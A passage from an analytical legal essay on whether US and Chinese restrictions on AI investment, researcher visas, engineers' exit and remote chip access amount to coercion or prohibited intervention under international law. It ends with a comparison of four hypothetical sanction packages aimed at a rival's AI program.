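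Within days of the restrictions, American toolmakers withdrew staff from the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. One of them, Gerald Yin, the head of the equipment maker AMEC, later appeared in its annual report as a Chinese citizen. The lasting effect is harder to measure because the same package of controls also cut off American machines. Any effect on AI work is indirect, through the supply of chips.

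### Visas for Chinese students and researchers

In May 2020, President Trump imposed the main American visa restriction aimed at Chinese researchers. It barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of sharing technology between companies and the army. President Biden kept the ban. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year.

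The second Trump administration threatened to go much further and then retreated. On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Two weeks later, after trade talks in London, Trump wrote that Chinese students could continue to attend American universities. In August he spoke of admitting 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then in the country, although the White House said this meant two years' worth of visas under existing policy.

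Other changes affected foreign engineers generally and did not single out China. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire foreign specialists. From February 2026 the government also favored better-paid applicants in the H-1B lottery, which probably helps senior AI engineers because their salaries are high.

International law gives states wide discretion over which foreigners to admit, so refusing a visa is a standard example of retorsion. Trade commitments can limit that discretion. In its World Trade Organization commitments on services, the United States promised to admit up to 65,000 specialists a year on temporary visas, and it owes other members equal treatment. A complete ban on Chinese engineers in that category might breach these obligations unless the security exception applied. The commitment does not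 cover most students, because they come to study rather than to supply a service.

A student already in the United States has a stronger legal position than an applicant in Beijing. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which the United States has ratified, gives no general right to enter a foreign country. But a country may expel a foreigner who is there lawfully only by a decision that follows the law, and the foreigner can normally contest it. These rights belong to the student, and breaching them would not by itself mean that the United States had coerced China.

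Rubio made no demands of China when he announced the student visa policy. In June, however, Trump presented student access as part of a bargain in which China would supply rare earths. That brought the visa threat closer to the extortion model, since China's mineral exports are within its reserved domain.

The pressure was still too light to make a convincing case of coercion. China has large universities, its students can go to other countries, and turning them away may even help its laboratories. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had spent time at American institutions.

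The United States arguably has more to lose. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top-tier researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Chinese researchers also tend to stay. A later Carnegie Endowment study found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. A visa ban strict enough to change these numbers would probably slow American AI work before it slowed China's.

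### Why a visa ban by nationality is not racial discrimination

The International Court of Justice's 2021 ruling in *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* makes a ban on Chinese citizens hard to challenge under the main treaty against racial discrimination, even though such a ban looks discriminatory in the ordinary sense of the word.

The treaty defines racial discrimination as distinctions based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Qatar argued that "national origin" included current nationality, so the United Arab Emirates had broken the treaty by expelling Qataris in 2017. The Court disagreed by eleven votes to six. It reasoned that a person's origin is fixed at birth, whereas nationality is a legal status that a state grants and a person can change. It also pointed to the treaty's exclusion of distinctions between citizens and non-citizens, and to the many states whose laws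 treat foreigners differently according to nationality.

Qatar also argued that the measures affected people of Qatari cultural origin, whatever their passports. The Court replied that any such effect was a side effect of a rule about nationality and did not amount to racial discrimination. Some of the dissenting judges would have given this claim a full hearing. The UN committee that monitors the treaty also takes a broader view than the Court. It has maintained since 2004 that unequal treatment based on citizenship can be discrimination if it is out of proportion to a legitimate aim.

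On the Court's reading, the United States could refuse visas to all Chinese citizens without breaching this treaty, but refusing a Canadian engineer a visa because her parents were Chinese would risk breaching it. A rule against everyone born in China would also be risky, because it would cover people who had long since become Canadian or Singaporean and would closely resemble a rule about origin. This matters in AI because many researchers have changed nationality during their careers. China could not easily take such a case to the Court, because both countries have opted out of its automatic jurisdiction under the treaty.

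China also imposes entry bans. Its new exit and entry rules require border and visa officials to enforce them against foreigners on its countermeasures list, its unreliable entity list and similar lists. China can defend these bans as retorsion on the same basis as American visa refusals.

### China's exit controls

Premier Li Qiang signed China's new exit and entry rules on July 22, 2026 (Mok, 2026, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*). The government published them on July 31, and they took effect on September 15. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) describes a fairly ordinary set of rules on travel warnings, applications and travel agents. Technology companies are worried about a provision in Article 4.

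Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism translation, 2026) allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to stop a citizen from leaving for violating export control or technology trade rules in ways that may endanger "national industrial security or technological security". The article sets no time limit for these bans, but it limits bans on its other two grounds (passport or border offences, and crimes abroad against national security) to three years. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception that could easily cover most cases involving advanced AI.

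Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that the person must have committed a violation. On their reading, officials may not ban someone only because of their job or employer, and the rules do not create a general system of exit approvals.

Officials had already set up something like an approval system for part of the AI industry. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission to travel abroad, whereas some engineers had previously only had to report their trips. The report, which ThePrint carried as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), says officials chose people by their importance to the country and not just by seniority or employer. Some DeepSeek staff also had to hand in their passports, according to Prior's *China's New Exit Controls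 On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (2026), and China barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while it investigated Meta's purchase of the company.

Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement was extended in September to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who needed permission even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site that summarised the report, notes that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether every restricted employee's family was affected.

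If Song and Guan are right, Article 4 cannot justify these approvals, since nobody has accused most of the engineers, or any of their children, of breaking a rule. The more likely basis is China's 2012 exit and entry law, which lets central departments stop people who may endanger national security or interests from leaving. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator said the new rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that the security grounds "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes him as adding that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only from actual cases.

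Nobody outside the government knows how many AI specialists need permission. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, counted some 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025. That figure covers court cases of every kind, so it is a poor guide to how many AI specialists are affected.

The controls could keep knowledge in China by making it harder for American companies to recruit there. They could also backfire. ThePrint points out that a young engineer who expects to need permission later has a good reason to leave early. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects China's limits on skilled workers to do it more damage than its limits on capital. Many leading researchers in the United States began in China, so a wide and lasting exit ban could affect American AI more than any of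 the visa measures has affected China's. So far there is no good evidence of an effect that large.

### The right to leave and the rights of states

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, "including his own". Article 12 of the ICCPR makes this right binding on the treaty's parties, which may restrict it only by law and only when necessary for a purpose such as national security or public order. China signed the ICCPR in 1998 but has never ratified it, so Article 12 does not bind China as a treaty rule. Critics therefore have to argue that the right to leave is customary international law, which is plausible but harder to prove because so many governments have restricted it.

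Article 12 of the ICCPR is still the best available standard for judging the controls. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 1999 that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. A temporary exit ban on someone who has illegally exported technology could pass this test. A standing requirement that an engineer who has done nothing wrong get approval to leave probably could not, if it rests only on what the engineer knows.

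The restrictions on family members are the hardest to defend. Young children have no model weights to leak, so restricting their travel presumably works by giving the parent a reason to come home. China has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which protects the right of children and parents living in different states to leave a country to stay in contact. This would help a child whose mother works in California, but not one who only wants to go on holiday to Japan.

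Even a clear violation of these rights would not make the exit controls a prohibited intervention, because the right to leave belongs to the engineer and the non-intervention rule protects states. The United States can still offer visas to Chinese engineers and run its AI industry as it likes. It had no right to the services of any particular engineer, and China has not demanded that it change a policy in exchange for letting engineers leave. American companies may lose recruits, much as Chinese companies lose investors under the American investment ban, but neither government loses control over its own decisions.

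The American chip rule also restricts a state's own people, but it burdens their rights much less. An American engineer can leave the country and escape the rule by giving up citizenship, though that is a considerable sacrifice. A Chinese engineer usually loses Chinese nationality by settling abroad and becoming a citizen of another country, as Song and Guan explain, and so must first be able to leave China.

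The same issue arose after 1972, when the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants, many of them Jewish, for the cost of their degrees. Congress responded in 1974 with the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet government called this interference in its internal affairs. The emigrants had a human rights complaint, but the American response raised the question of intervention because it contained a demand. If Washington now offered to relax its chip controls in return for free travel by Chinese engineers, China could make the same objection. Whether the objection succeeded would depend partly on whether China is bound to respect the right to leave, since a state is not free to choose a policy that violates its obligations.

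Exit bans are more dangerous to relations between states when they apply to foreigners. In December 2018, Canada arrested a senior executive of the Chinese company Huawei at the request of the United States. Days later, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It released them in September 2021, just after Canada released the executive. China denied using them as leverage. Barring a foreign AI researcher from leaving until the researcher's government dropped an export control would closely fit the extortion model, although lawyers would still disagree about whether holding one person was severe enough to coerce a state.

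## The US rule on remote access to AI chips

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting American AI chips abroad that they are barred from buying. The rule is mostly a refusal to supply China, like the ban on investment, although some Chinese companies will lose access to computers they already use. The countries that host those computers have a stronger legal complaint than China, because the department also warned them of import restrictions and other penalties if they tolerate evasion of the rule.

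### How a company can rent chips it may not buy

Suppose an AI company in Hangzhou wants to train a model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the United States does not let Nvidia sell to China. A company in Malaysia buys the chips, puts them in a data centre and rents them out. The engineers in Hangzhou send their code and training data to Malaysia over the internet, train the model there and download it, so the chips never enter China.

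Until November, such remote access was generally legal under American law because the export controls covered the chip but not its remote use. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

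The Chinese company could not open a Malaysian subsidiary and buy the chips itself without a licence. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a licence requirement from November 2023 applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. But the company could rent access to chips that someone else owned.

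Chinese organisations' remote use of Nvidia chips has varied widely in scale. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 through an intermediary on Amazon cloud servers with banned Nvidia chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies.

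### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 16, although it said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The rule requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip knowing that a data centre anywhere outside the United States will use it to give certain customers a "significant volume" of computing power. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. The rule does not ban renting as such.

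"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure called aggregate TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between connected buildings. An operator that owns its chips also needs a licence if it later starts serving these customers above the limit. Operators that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

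A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

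The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, so the 90 days run out on February 17, 2027. Its text makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, which happened that day, and Morrison Foerster gives the same date. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 16, reported instead that the rule took effect immediately.

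BIS regulated the supply of chips but not their rental, which leaves some gaps. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, would extend export controls to remote access. It has passed the House but is not yet law.

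### How many chips the limit allows

TPP stands for total processing performance. BIS introduced it in 2023 to compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second at its theoretical peak. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Manufacturers usually advertise speeds that already count both operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips.

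Nvidia's H200, a common chip for AI, has a peak of about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is about 758. A newer chip reaches the limit sooner:

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Chips to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 15,000 | 4 | about 60,000 | about 200 |

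DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips, each about as fast as an H200, which is roughly 2.7 times the limit. A university department could do a good deal of research below the limit, but a company could not train a leading model at a single site without exceeding it.

### What China can complain of

China would have trouble naming an obligation that the rule breaks. The chips go to Malaysia or Brazil, so the GATT's ban on export restrictions protects those countries more directly than it protects China. The WTO's agreement on services mainly obliges members to admit foreign services, not to ensure that foreigners can sell them to each other. China's commerce ministry suggested another source of obligation when it said the rule departs from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access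 to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A summit understanding can bind a state if both leaders intend it to, but most are political. The International Court of Justice regarded the Sandinistas' promises of 1979 as political too.

The rule bears on China's reserved domain. BIS wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips, and it fears such models could help with weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. China has renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so it cannot object to pressure aimed only at those. But it is free to build conventional weapons and civilian AI. Competition was also part of the rule's appeal, at least in Congress. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar said the rule would "help protect America's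 lead in the AI race".

The United States did not tie the rule to any demand on China, so the rule does not fit the extortion model. That could change quickly, since BIS issued the rule just before the Shenzhen summit. An offer to relax the rule in return for rare earths would resemble the bargain Trump proposed over student visas.

For now China would have to argue that it is losing control over its own AI development. Its companies never owned the chips in Malaysia, but some use them today, and cutting off existing access is harder to defend than refusing new access. The May guidance, by contrast, did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

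The November rule is also harder to defend than the investment ban because it blocks willing sellers in other countries. The 1986 Nicaragua ruling offers little support for it, since the US embargo in that case left third countries free to trade. The US government responds that the sellers depend on American technology. This is true and helps justify the rule somewhat, but the sellers have already paid for that technology.

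Even so, the harm to China looks too limited to be coercive. The tenants have three months to finish their work or find other computers, and the exemption for recommendation systems spares the shopping and social media services that ordinary people would miss first. Chinese companies can use chips at home, including domestic ones, and can still rent smaller amounts abroad. Research by the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), suggests that Chinese labs may train their models in China and run the finished ones overseas. The consultancy also counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, but that figure measures contracts, and many of the losses will fall on the operators and their lenders.

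China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The jurisdiction charge is stronger because the United States does interfere in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and China can object to this without proving coercion. The commerce ministry also promised "countermeasures" if Washington persists. These would be countermeasures in the legal sense only if the rule violated China's rights under international law, but China could respond with retorsion either way.

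### Cutting off a service in use

Some recent cutoffs have taken effect in far less than ninety days. On July 18, 2025, the European Union put sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns about 49 percent. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost their email and Teams accounts, and the company said it could no longer reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services within days of the suit. The refinery kept running, so the worst effects were on office work and Indian confidence in American software.

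Nayara said that Microsoft made this decision alone, based on its own reading of the EU sanctions, and that neither American nor Indian law required it. India's government had said that it does not recognise unilateral sanctions, but that position did not protect Nayara while the accounts were down.

In 2019, by contrast, Adobe told customers in Venezuela that it would deactivate their accounts in about three weeks because of an American executive order. The order targeted the Venezuelan government and did not ban all business with Venezuelans, so Adobe seems to have read it very cautiously. Adobe kept the accounts open after the US government gave it a licence.

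In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit was storing data from mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said that this violated its terms of service. No other state had told it to disable the services.

The loss of data may matter more in law than the loss of software. Microsoft was free to stop providing email, subject to its contract, but Nayara's messages and files belonged to Nayara. Locking a customer out of its own data is closer to disabling its property than to withholding a service. The same would be true if an operator closed a Chinese company's account while the company's half-trained model was still on a server in Johor. The notice period in the November rule gives tenants time to copy their work and leave, which makes the rule much easier to defend. A government that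 ordered an overnight cutoff would lose that defence, and the harm would be much worse if the customer were a hospital network or a tax office.

### When a company's refusal is a state's act

The rule against intervention binds states, so a target has to connect a cutoff to a government before it can complain of intervention. A company's nationality is not enough. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles, a state is responsible for a company's conduct in a few situations:

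- The law gives the company governmental powers, and it is using them (Article 5).
- The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8).
- The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

The test of control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the contras' own violations of the laws of war, although it had trained, armed and paid them, because nobody had proved that it had effective control over the operations in which the violations took place. Regulating Microsoft, or buying a lot of software from it, falls far short of effective control. An official's telephone call telling Microsoft to close a particular account could be enough, if the target could prove the call took place.

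Often the target does not need these rules. A law that forces a company to refuse service is an act of the state, so the target can complain about the law directly. For example, a Malaysian operator that evicts a Chinese tenant because BIS denied it a licence is carrying out an American decision. In the Nayara case, India's complaint would be against the EU if EU law required the suspension. If Microsoft misread the law, the suspension was a private mistake, and Nayara was right to take it to an ordinary court.

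Cases are harder when companies do more than the law requires, and the November rule produced many such cases. Citing a CNBC report, Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that companies selling Nvidia chips have told data-centre operators they will supply nothing if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies. The rule allows rentals below 12 million TPP, and Nvidia's earlier policy was to refuse customers who rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies.

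This caution is understandable. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller that ignores warning signs can be liable for what its customer does later. Refusing every customer with a Chinese tenant is also cheaper than investigating each one.

The effects spread through the industry within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had its AI server manufacturers stop shipping to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order, and that banks paused loans for related projects. Owners have put thousands of B300s up for sale, many of them bought for data centres serving Chinese companies. Stan adds that Asian data centres are now seeking American customers and that the rental price of a B300 fell about 7 percent in a month.

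Article 8 does not make the United States responsible for sellers' decisions to set stricter terms than the rule requires. The rule's heavy penalties made that reaction foreseeable, but a foreseeable reaction is not an instruction. Such reactions are still relevant to severity, because a tribunal that counted only the rentals the rule forbids would misjudge how much pressure it put on China or Malaysia. It therefore seems right to include the predictable part of the damage when measuring what the government did, even though the sellers chose the stricter terms themselves.

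### The warning to host countries

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil all belong to the WTO, so they can make the treaty argument that China can't. A licence requirement for chips shipped to them is an export restriction under Article XI of the GATT, and singling out five countries may also break the rule on equal treatment. The exemption for American companies further disadvantages local firms, which now have to wait for a licence when American competitors nearby do not. The United States would invoke the security exception, which is as untested here as it was for the Affiliates Rule.

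They can also object to the rule's reach. A Malaysian company that owns its chips and keeps them in Malaysia now needs American permission to take on a large Chinese customer. The United States made a similar claim in 1982, when it tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so a state cannot use them to claim authority over whoever holds them abroad. President Reagan withdrew the measures within months, and governments have disagreed about such claims ever since.

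The usual American defence is that a foreign buyer accepts the conditions attached to the chip. This works for chips bought after November 19, but is weaker for an operator that bought its chips while BIS's published position was that renting them out was legal. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about whether those earlier arrangements were lawful "significant but contestable".

Coercion is a separate question, and the rule's passage on evasion matters more to it than the licences do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and consider consequences for them, which could include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status under American export law. BIS could also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List.

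The passage is hard to read as anything but a demand, although BIS did not phrase it as one. A government that wants to avoid the consequences has to stop companies on its territory from doing what an American regulation forbids. No state has a general duty to enforce another's regulations, so the decision whether to enforce them falls within its reserved domain. The listed consequences serve as the threat, so the passage fits Milanovic's extortion model.

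The United States has some good replies. If "evasion" means smuggling with false customs papers, host governments have their own reasons to stop it, and asking them to do so is hardly domination. Some may also have promised to help. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, and that October it signed a trade agreement with the United States that included commitments on export controls. To the extent that these commitments are in force, Malaysia is not entirely free to ignore evasion. Judge Schwebel made the same argument about Nicaragua, and it is stronger when the promise is in a trade agreement.

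A threat of new licence requirements for chips is also easier to justify than a threat of import restrictions. A supplier may normally refuse to deal with a country that lets its goods reach a rival. Restricting imports of Malaysian furniture or Thai rubber would put pressure on governments by harming people who have nothing to do with chips. It would probably also breach the GATT, unless the security exception applied. A lawyer who thinks coercion requires a wrongful act could therefore find it more easily in the threat of import restrictions than in the threat of licence requirements.

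The severity of these steps is impossible to judge yet because BIS said only that it "will consider" them, named no country as an offender and gave no figures. That is much vaguer than the tariff threat over Greenland, which had a rate and a starting date. The passage is probably best read as a warning that could become coercion, depending on what Washington asks for and how hard it pushes. Suppose Malaysia enforced its own permit rules against smugglers but let Chinese companies keep renting, as Malaysian law allows, and the United States then restricted exports to Malaysia until it ended the rentals. The United States would be pressing Malaysia to change a lawful policy, and Malaysia's claim of prohibited intervention would be stronger than any China could bring against the rule.

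## A combined package meant to stop a rival's AI program

The investment ban, the limits on researchers and the rule on remote chip access each look more like retorsion against China than prohibited intervention. But a government that wanted to stop a rival's AI program would use them together, and the defence of each has relied partly on what China could still get elsewhere. The 1986 judgment is little help, because the Court rejected Nicaragua's argument that the economic measures against it together amounted to intervention, without explaining why. On most views of coercion, the number of measures matters less than whether the government attaches a demand to them.

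### What changes when the measures work together

Lawful acts do not ordinarily become unlawful because a state performs several of them. The International Law Commission's 2001 Articles recognise wrongs that consist of a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful", and the commentary gives apartheid as an example. In such cases the rule itself forbids a pattern of conduct. The non-intervention rule forbids coercion, so a package breaches it only if the measures together coerce the target.

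A package can still be better evidence of purpose than a single measure. A government may have many reasons to restrict foreign investment, but if it also withdraws its engineers and cuts off access to rented chips, it is probably trying to hold back the rival's industry. Some supporters of the American measures see money and technology as one problem. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argued that capital can speed up militarily useful technology "just as surely as technology transfer can", according to the Associated Press.

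A package may also do more harm than its parts would separately, since one measure can remove the substitute that made another bearable. A Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia can turn to chips made at home. But the Treasury's October proposal would ban American investment in Chinese high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and in inputs for an older method of printing chips, as Rhodium Group notes. The 2022 chip rule already keeps Americans from servicing many of the machines in advanced Chinese factories. These limits on investment and servicing therefore slow the replacement of the rented chips.

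This extra harm still comes from withholding. If a state may withhold its money and may withhold its engineers, it is hard to find a rule that requires it to supply one when it withholds the other.

### What officials say the aim is

American officials most often say their aim is military. Congress found limits on investment in certain dual-use technologies necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs*. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke more broadly of keeping American investment out of adversaries' "critical technologies", a phrase that also covers civilian work.

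The Commerce Department described its November rule on remote access more narrowly, as a way to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule therefore enforces the older chip controls, and its underlying purpose is the same as theirs.

Others talk openly about competition. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect the American lead in AI and said the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". China would certainly cite his press statement as evidence of the rule's purpose, but it is weaker evidence than the words of the agencies that wrote the rule.

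These statements describe a policy of withholding, and none includes a demand that China halt its AI program or keep it below a certain size. A government that wants to keep its lead has a reason to slow its rival for as long as the race lasts, but it doesn't need the rival to stop.

### Proposals that go further

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes economic measures milder than its reputation might suggest. Sellers of high-end AI chips would need a licence identifying the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. More inspectors would check that the chips were still where their owners had declared them to be, and anyone who diverted chips could face fines, prosecution or a ban on future shipments.

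The aim is to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The paper cites chips rerouted from Singapore to China as an example of smuggling, so it takes the existing controls on China for granted. But it does not propose to halt China's program by economic means. It relies on the threat of sabotage against rival superpowers, and covert sabotage is not retorsion if it breaches an obligation owed to the target.

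Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could require regular authorisation to keep working and shut down without it. This would raise a problem under the control model if a government used the lock on chips a foreign customer had already bought. It would be disabling the customer's property, which is much harder to defend than refusing a sale. The government could answer that the customer accepted the lock when it bought the chips.

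*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with the full text of a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

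The draft covers all three kinds of measure. Members could not fund, host or teach prohibited research, or supply chips for it. They would not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty and, according to the commentary, could also stop outsiders from renting chips in member countries. If a state inside or outside the treaty still tried to build superintelligence, members would normally turn to trade restrictions, sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans before anything more drastic.

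In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines that China and the NATO countries have accepted a limit on AI training. Finke expects them to press other states to sign, because the dangers of AI threaten everyone, not only the countries that develop it.

That is a serious reason to want every country inside the treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, so an outsider may go on training large models however many others have stopped. The UN Security Council could change this with a binding decision, and Scher and colleagues list an appeal to the Council among the early steps. The United States and China can each veto such a decision, so they might use this route together against a smaller state but could not use it against each other.

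### One package in four versions

Suppose a large economy, the sender, wants a rival's AI program to stop. It bans its people from investing in the rival's AI companies or working for them, refuses visas to the rival's AI researchers, and stops the rival's companies from renting its AI chips. The sender uses no force, gives customers time to recover their data, and does not threaten third countries. Except in version D, it breaks no obligation owed to the rival.

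If the package includes a demand, it is that the rival stop all training runs above 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that many, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. The rival would therefore have to give up runs of a size that a Chinese company had already reached by January 2025.

| Version | Only force and agreed examples | Wrongful act | Severe harm | Control model |
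|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all three measures, no demand | Not coercion: no force and no demand | Not coercion: no demand, and every measure is lawful | Not coercion: harm without a demand is not extortion | Probably not: the sender withholds only its own money, people and chips |
| B: the same, until the rival stops training above the limit | Not coercion: states have not agreed to include economic pressure | Not coercion: every measure is lawful | Coercion if the harm is severe enough, since the rival is free to train large models | Probably not: the demand does not change what the rival loses |
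| C: as B, but the rival has accepted the limit by treaty | Not coercion, as in B | Not coercion, as in B | Not intervention, even if the harm is severe: the rival has given up this choice | Probably not, though the treaty removes only the larger runs from the reserved domain |
| D: as B, but one measure breaks a treaty owed to the rival | Not coercion: a broken treaty is not force | Coercion, unless an exception or a valid countermeasure excuses the breach | As in B: illegality does not make the harm greater | Probably not, unless the sender had promised the rival what it now withholds |

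Version A is closest to current American policy. The three thresholds set how bad the harm must be when a state uses it to back a demand, so they barely apply here, where the sender demands nothing. The rival could cite Bowett's argument that an improper purpose can make lawful pressure coercive, but the sender is not pressing the rival to decide anything. That leaves the control model, under which the sender's intent is plain but the rival keeps its own laboratories, engineers and computers.

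Past practice also supports the sender's legal case. For more than four decades, Western governments coordinated their export controls against the Communist bloc, including controls on semiconductors, through a committee called CoCom. That practice would be hard to explain if customary international law forbade states from jointly denying technology to a rival. Scher and colleagues cite CoCom as a precedent for withholding AI chips.

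The choice of threshold matters most in version B. The measures are the same as in version A and may harm the rival no more, but the offer to lift them turns the package into a demand backed by harm. The offer also gives the rival a way out that it lacked in version A, but the extortion model protects the rival's freedom to decide, and the sender tries to dictate a decision only in version B.

A severity threshold, applied carelessly, could also rule out ordinary arms control. Suppose the sender had withheld chips for years for its own security, then offered to sell them if both countries accepted the same limit on training. That looks like a bargain between equals. New measures imposed to get a limit the sender would not accept itself would be much harder to defend.

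In version C the rival has a legal duty to stay below the limit, so the sender may press it to comply. But if the treaty lets each country choose how to prove compliance, a demand for one particular kind of inspection would again fall within the rival's reserved domain. The rival's duty helps the sender less under the control model, where the test is what the measures take away, because a chip shortage also hampers the smaller training runs that the treaty still allows.

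The rival might also withdraw from the treaty. Finke recommends letting a state do so in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Version C would then become version B when the notice ran out, unless the withdrawal was invalid. An argument over validity could continue for years, since the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

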